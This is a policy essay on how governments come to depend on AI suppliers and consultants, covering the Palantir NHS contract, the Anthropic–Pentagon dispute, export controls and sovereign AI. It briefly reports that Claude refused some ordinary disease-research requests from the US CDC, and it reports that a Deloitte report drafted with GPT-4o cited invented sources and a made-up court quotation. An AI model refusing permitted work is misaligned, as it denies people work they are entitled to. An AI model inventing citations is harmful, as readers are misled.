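The government had a chance to leave its £330M NHS contract with Palantir in 2027. It was reviewing the contract by June 2026, after MPs had called reliance on Palantir a weakness (Constantin, 2026, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*). In November the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir would stay until 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The next contract will favour open standards, which make it easier for one company's system to work with another's. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain.

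The government plans to start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. If it starts in July, it will choose a supplier around January 2029, about two months before Palantir's contract ends in March. If it starts after September, the contract will end before it chooses one. Hospitals will have little or no time to move to a new system unless Palantir wins again or stays longer. An independent review of the current platform, led by Imperial College London, is not due to finish until 2029, so the NHS may have to choose the next platform before it has the final results.

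Foxglove, a campaign group that wants Palantir out of the NHS, argues in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) that ministers could have given notice now. *One end date is not an exit*, by the blogger EuropeanPowell (2026), reports that Foxglove also says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If so, the government could have used the 2027 exit without cutting hospitals off, and the same support could cover a late handover in 2029.

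An extension doesn't prove lock-in, because a satisfied customer would also want to stay. Marsden (2026) notes in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that MPs and doctors dispute the platform's value, but ministers may disagree with them. Full lock-in also means staying on worse terms, and here the government used an option it had from the start. Better evidence of lock-in is that a minister who says he wants less dependence expects to need more than two years to reduce it.

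Palantir also works for public bodies outside the NHS. Good Law Project reports that the company received a £240 million contract from the Ministry of Defence and a £20 million one from the National Energy System Operator, both without competition.

### Consultancies as go-betweens

Buying AI does not necessarily reduce a government's use of consultants. Accenture and PwC belong to Palantir's NHS group, and KPMG and EY will train civil servants. In the United States, Stanton told the companies reselling software to agencies that the government would still need help installing it, connecting it to older systems and keeping it secure.

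Consultants also use AI in the advice they sell. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

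The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o under the department's own licence, so the department was paying Deloitte for independence and for skill in using the model. An independent review has to come from outside, so hiring a firm was not a sign that the department had lost ability. But the department was still responsible for checking the result, and looking up references requires no knowledge of AI. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the department had published the report.

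## Where the comparison with consultants holds and where it fails

The Australian department could have checked Deloitte's references and didn't. Mazzucato fears that governments which buy AI will lose the ability to check at all. In February 2025, in *Resisting digital feudalism*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, she wrote that higher private-sector pay and decades of outsourcing to consultants had already drained the state of expertise. She then asked what would happen once five companies held most of the technical knowledge. Spelled out, the argument from consultants to AI runs like this:

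1. Officials learn by doing the work, and buying AI takes some of that work away from them.
2. Officials who lack this practice cannot specify, check or replace what they buy.
3. Suppliers want different things from the public.
4. The government therefore loses control of its own work, and of the companies it is supposed to regulate.

The research on consultants gives only limited support to the warning about dependence on AI companies, because it measured costs and counted managers but didn't test what officials could do. The warning's premises need evidence about AI itself.

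### What officials stop practising

Ministries have never built models like Claude or ChatGPT, so the skills they risk losing by buying one are those officials use in ordinary work, such as reading responses to a consultation, drafting advice or deciding a benefit claim. An official who reads 500 responses learns which objections keep coming up and who makes them. If she reads an AI summary instead, she has to trust that it includes those objections.

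AI could take over more of this work than consultants did. Few departments would pay a consultant's day rate for routine letters, whereas a chatbot can write them for almost nothing. But an official can also use a model to do something her department used to buy, such as analysing a large dataset or writing a small program, and learn from doing it. The first premise is therefore true of some uses of AI, and the opposite is true of others.

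Figures on research spending give some support to Mazzucato's claim that the state had lost expertise before AI arrived. Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic (2026), in *Technological Sovereignty, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex*, show that businesses paid for about half of American research and development in the 1980s and close to 80% in 2025. In Britain their share rose from 47% to about 76%. But these shares would rise even if public research stayed the same size while companies spent more. The figures also don't show that consultants played any part in the change. If AI companies pay much better, governments would struggle to keep specialists even if they had never hired a consultant.

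### Checking what somebody else found

A recent discovery in cryptography tests the second premise. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

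Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, although the NCSC had not made it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which has employed its own codebreakers for generations, so the state never stopped doing cryptography itself. The case is evidence against the idea that AI leaves every government unable to check results, but it fits Mazzucato's view that people keep an ability by using it.

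It is also a favourable case for the government, for two reasons. The NCSC heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its verdict may rest partly on American work. And a method for breaking a code is usually much easier to check than to find, because a mathematician can follow the reasoning or try the method on a small example. A department that buys a system to rank benefit claims can check it only with staff who have decided claims themselves and a large set of past decisions that they know to be right.

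Britain could confirm the finding but had little say over it. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Whitehouse referred journalists to the US National Security Agency when they asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are now bringing forward their move to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027. This newer encryption is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems. It may be right, since Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and said the newer encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. But outsiders cannot judge which timetable is more sensible while the methods stay secret.

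### Who can take a model away

A client still has the consultant's report after the consultant leaves, but a department that uses a model through the supplier's service has nothing that works without that service. The supplier can also decide who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. This safety decision may have been wise, but it meant that a company chose who could use the model to find security flaws in their own software.

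A supplier can unintentionally restrict a government's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version, whose safeguards suited the general public but not disease researchers. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

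The order comes from a much larger dispute. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, partly because it thought Claude too unreliable for them. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

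The two threats imply opposite things about dependence, because a government that can do without a supplier has no need to compel it. In practice the Pentagon was somewhere in between, since it also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Six months is a short time to replace a supplier by the standards of government computing, but it is far too long to go without the model if the supplier has switched it off.

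Anthropic could not have done that, because it had no access to the Pentagon's version of Claude once the model was running. The company couldn't see what the department did with Claude, and its usage limits existed only in the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hidden. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

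A second court, a federal appeals court in Washington, has since sided with the government under a different law. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, reasoning that the defence secretary should weigh such risks. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

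This dispute complicates the premise that suppliers and the public want different things. Anthropic and the Defense Department wanted different things, but an American who worries about surveillance may think the company served the public better. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes a more careful objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. On this view, the trouble with depending on Anthropic is that voters cannot remove its management, whether or not they like its current rules. That seems right to the extent that a supplier really has this power, but in this case Anthropic mostly had a contract rather than the power to withhold or alter the technology.

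Governments outside the United States face a further risk that has no close parallel in consulting. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so American users lost access too. The controls lasted until 30 June. A British department that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to move it to another model over a weekend, through no fault of its own or Anthropic's. Using another American company might not have avoided the risk, since DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

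### Regulating your own supplier

Governments have already taken advice from consultants with a stake in the rules being written, as the PwC leak in Australia showed. But a tax authority employs people who know tax law about as well as PwC's advisers do. Officials who regulate AI, by contrast, may depend on the companies to explain what the models can do, and Mazzucato complains that developers hide their training data and the limits they place on their models.

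The June export controls show that a government can stop a model without much technical knowledge, but it needs more to decide whether it should and on what terms to let the model return. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government therefore needed people who could judge the company's assurances. This doesn't prove that Anthropic set its own conditions, since regulators in other industries also talk to the companies they regulate.

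Crespi and colleagues argue that a government's freedom of action depends on its bargaining power with the few companies that control essential technology, and that even the United States can end up following those companies' interests. The Pentagon dispute fits poorly with their claim about the United States, because the president cut a leading AI company out of federal work in an afternoon. He did so partly because he had other suppliers. A smaller country has to choose from the same few American companies and has much less business to withhold.

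### Easier to leave, in some ways

Mazzucato's five companies and Hegseth's many vendors are both reasonable descriptions of the market, because five suppliers are few enough to raise worries about competition but enough to give any one customer a real choice. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), by economists at Cambridge's Bennett School, takes the middle view that few parts of the AI supply chain lack any alternative, but that governments have planned too little for using the alternatives they have.

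One alternative is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the trained model, so a government can run a copy on its own computers and keep it whatever happens to the developer. The developer can't withdraw that copy, raise its price or see what officials type into it. Consultancies can't offer an equivalent, because a client can't copy their staff. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies suggest that Britain should be a "fast follower", waiting to see which advances prove useful and then finding cheaper ways to achieve them. They take encouragement from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model caused a fall in technology shares in January 2025.

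A government that relies on an open-weight model is always somewhat behind the newest models. That hardly matters for sorting letters, but it may matter a great deal for defending a network against attackers who have the newest models. The government also needs computers to run its copy and engineers to maintain it, so an open-weight model reduces dependence on the developer only if the government already has some in-house capability.

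AI may also let small teams build what they once had to buy. If one engineer at a tax authority could use a model to write in a few months a program that would once have taken a team a year or two, the authority would have less need for huge contracts like those that tied HMRC to Capgemini.

The authority would still depend on a model while its engineer wrote the program, but the finished program would keep running if the model disappeared. That is much better than running a service that calls a supplier's model for every case. The engineer would also have to know what a good program looks like. AI may reduce the number of experts a project needs, but in a department with no experts, nobody would notice when the new program was wrong.

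### The case for buying faster

The think tank Re:State sees more danger in governments adopting AI too slowly. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, describes a British department that wants a leading model but has no clear way to buy one. The government signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these did not give departments a way to buy the companies' products. None of the three is on any of the four main lists through which government buys most of its technology. Departments can get some models through their cloud contracts, but their purchasing staff are often unsure whether the rules allow it. Hill adds that no official wants to be the one who chose a supplier the department then couldn't leave. Too much fear of lock-in can therefore leave a department without any official AI tool.

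Delay doesn't keep AI out of the department. Re:State surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025, and 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. This is a strong point against delay, because officials who use their own accounts depend on the same companies without a contract, and their managers have no record of what they use AI for.

Evidence on what government loses by adopting AI later is much weaker. In late 2024 the government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A trial at the Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, and an evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence that productivity rose. Models have improved much since then, so officials could probably save more time now. But Hill also warns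 that the organisation may not benefit if staff just work a little less hard on the same tasks.

The main proposal in Re:State's *The Scaling State* (2026) fits Mazzucato's argument fairly well. Central government would pay for technical teams inside departments, which would choose where AI could help most, test it there and get more money as they showed results. The report's 20 ideas also include an independent Office for Technology Assessment. Accenture, which supported the research, has an interest in more government AI because it sells such work and belongs to Palantir's NHS group. However, employing more engineers in departments would not obviously help it sell consultancy.

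### Remedies

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a state can rebuild technical skill quickly. Shearer and Davies wrote in 2025, when the institute was less than two years old, that it was already one of the most significant groups of AI experts outside industry. Its staff now produce results that other parts of government use. In December 2026 two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to make less of their equipment reachable from the internet and to fix flaws within hours.

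The institute is a limited remedy. It needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release, and Shearer and Davies worry that it may end up giving free services and publicity to the companies whose models it tests. An expert in hacking tests also cannot tell the Department for Work and Pensions whether a system treats disabled claimants fairly. For that, the department needs its own staff who understand both the benefit and the model. The hospital study also suggests that in-house expertise helps, since trusts with more planners and analysts spent less on consultants.

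Contract terms are cheaper, and researchers on consultancy have thought about them for longer. *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector*, from the University of Bristol, recommends limits on repeat business, published evaluations and more attention to knowledge transfer. It argues that procurement rules alone are unlikely to work, because clients and consultants often share an interest in secrecy.

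These ideas need adjusting for AI. A limit on repeat business makes little sense for a service that officials use every day, but a department could regularly run the same cases through a rival model to learn what switching would involve. Knowledge transfer is harder, since no AI company will teach a client how to train its best model, but a company could hand over test results, known faults and the instructions that make a system work. The most valuable contract term may be the one the Pentagon already had, which let it run a version of the model where the supplier could not reach it. Even with that term, a foreign government could not get the next version if the US government forbade the sale.

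Fear of that prohibition is the main reason for "sovereign" AI, which a country owns or controls itself. Britain launched a Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million for British start-ups. Darling, in *Who owns the future?*, reports that more than a third of the companies it has backed are US-owned, and that the government attached no conditions to stop them moving abroad or being sold to a large American company. His campaign group, The New Contract, obtained the figures through freedom of information requests and wants a more interventionist policy. A US-owned company may still have its staff and computers outside America. But since the fund is meant to reduce dependence on American companies, the government should at least ask for some protection against a sale.

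France has gone further through its own purchasing, with plans to replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a home-grown tool, Visio, for 200,000 civil servants by 2027. Many companies can make video-call software, so this is a modest start. A leading AI model needs far more computing power, and Darling reports that Amazon and Microsoft control up to 80% of the British cloud market, so a British model might well run on American-owned machines.

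In *Governing AI for the public interest* (The Jordan Times, 2025), Mazzucato and the economist Tommaso Valletti argue for public AI infrastructure, but they also insist that AI must add to investment in the public sector's own abilities, not replace it. That investment would matter even if the infrastructure were built. A British supplier would protect the government from an American export order, but the supplier's engineers would still be the ones who learned why the system made mistakes.
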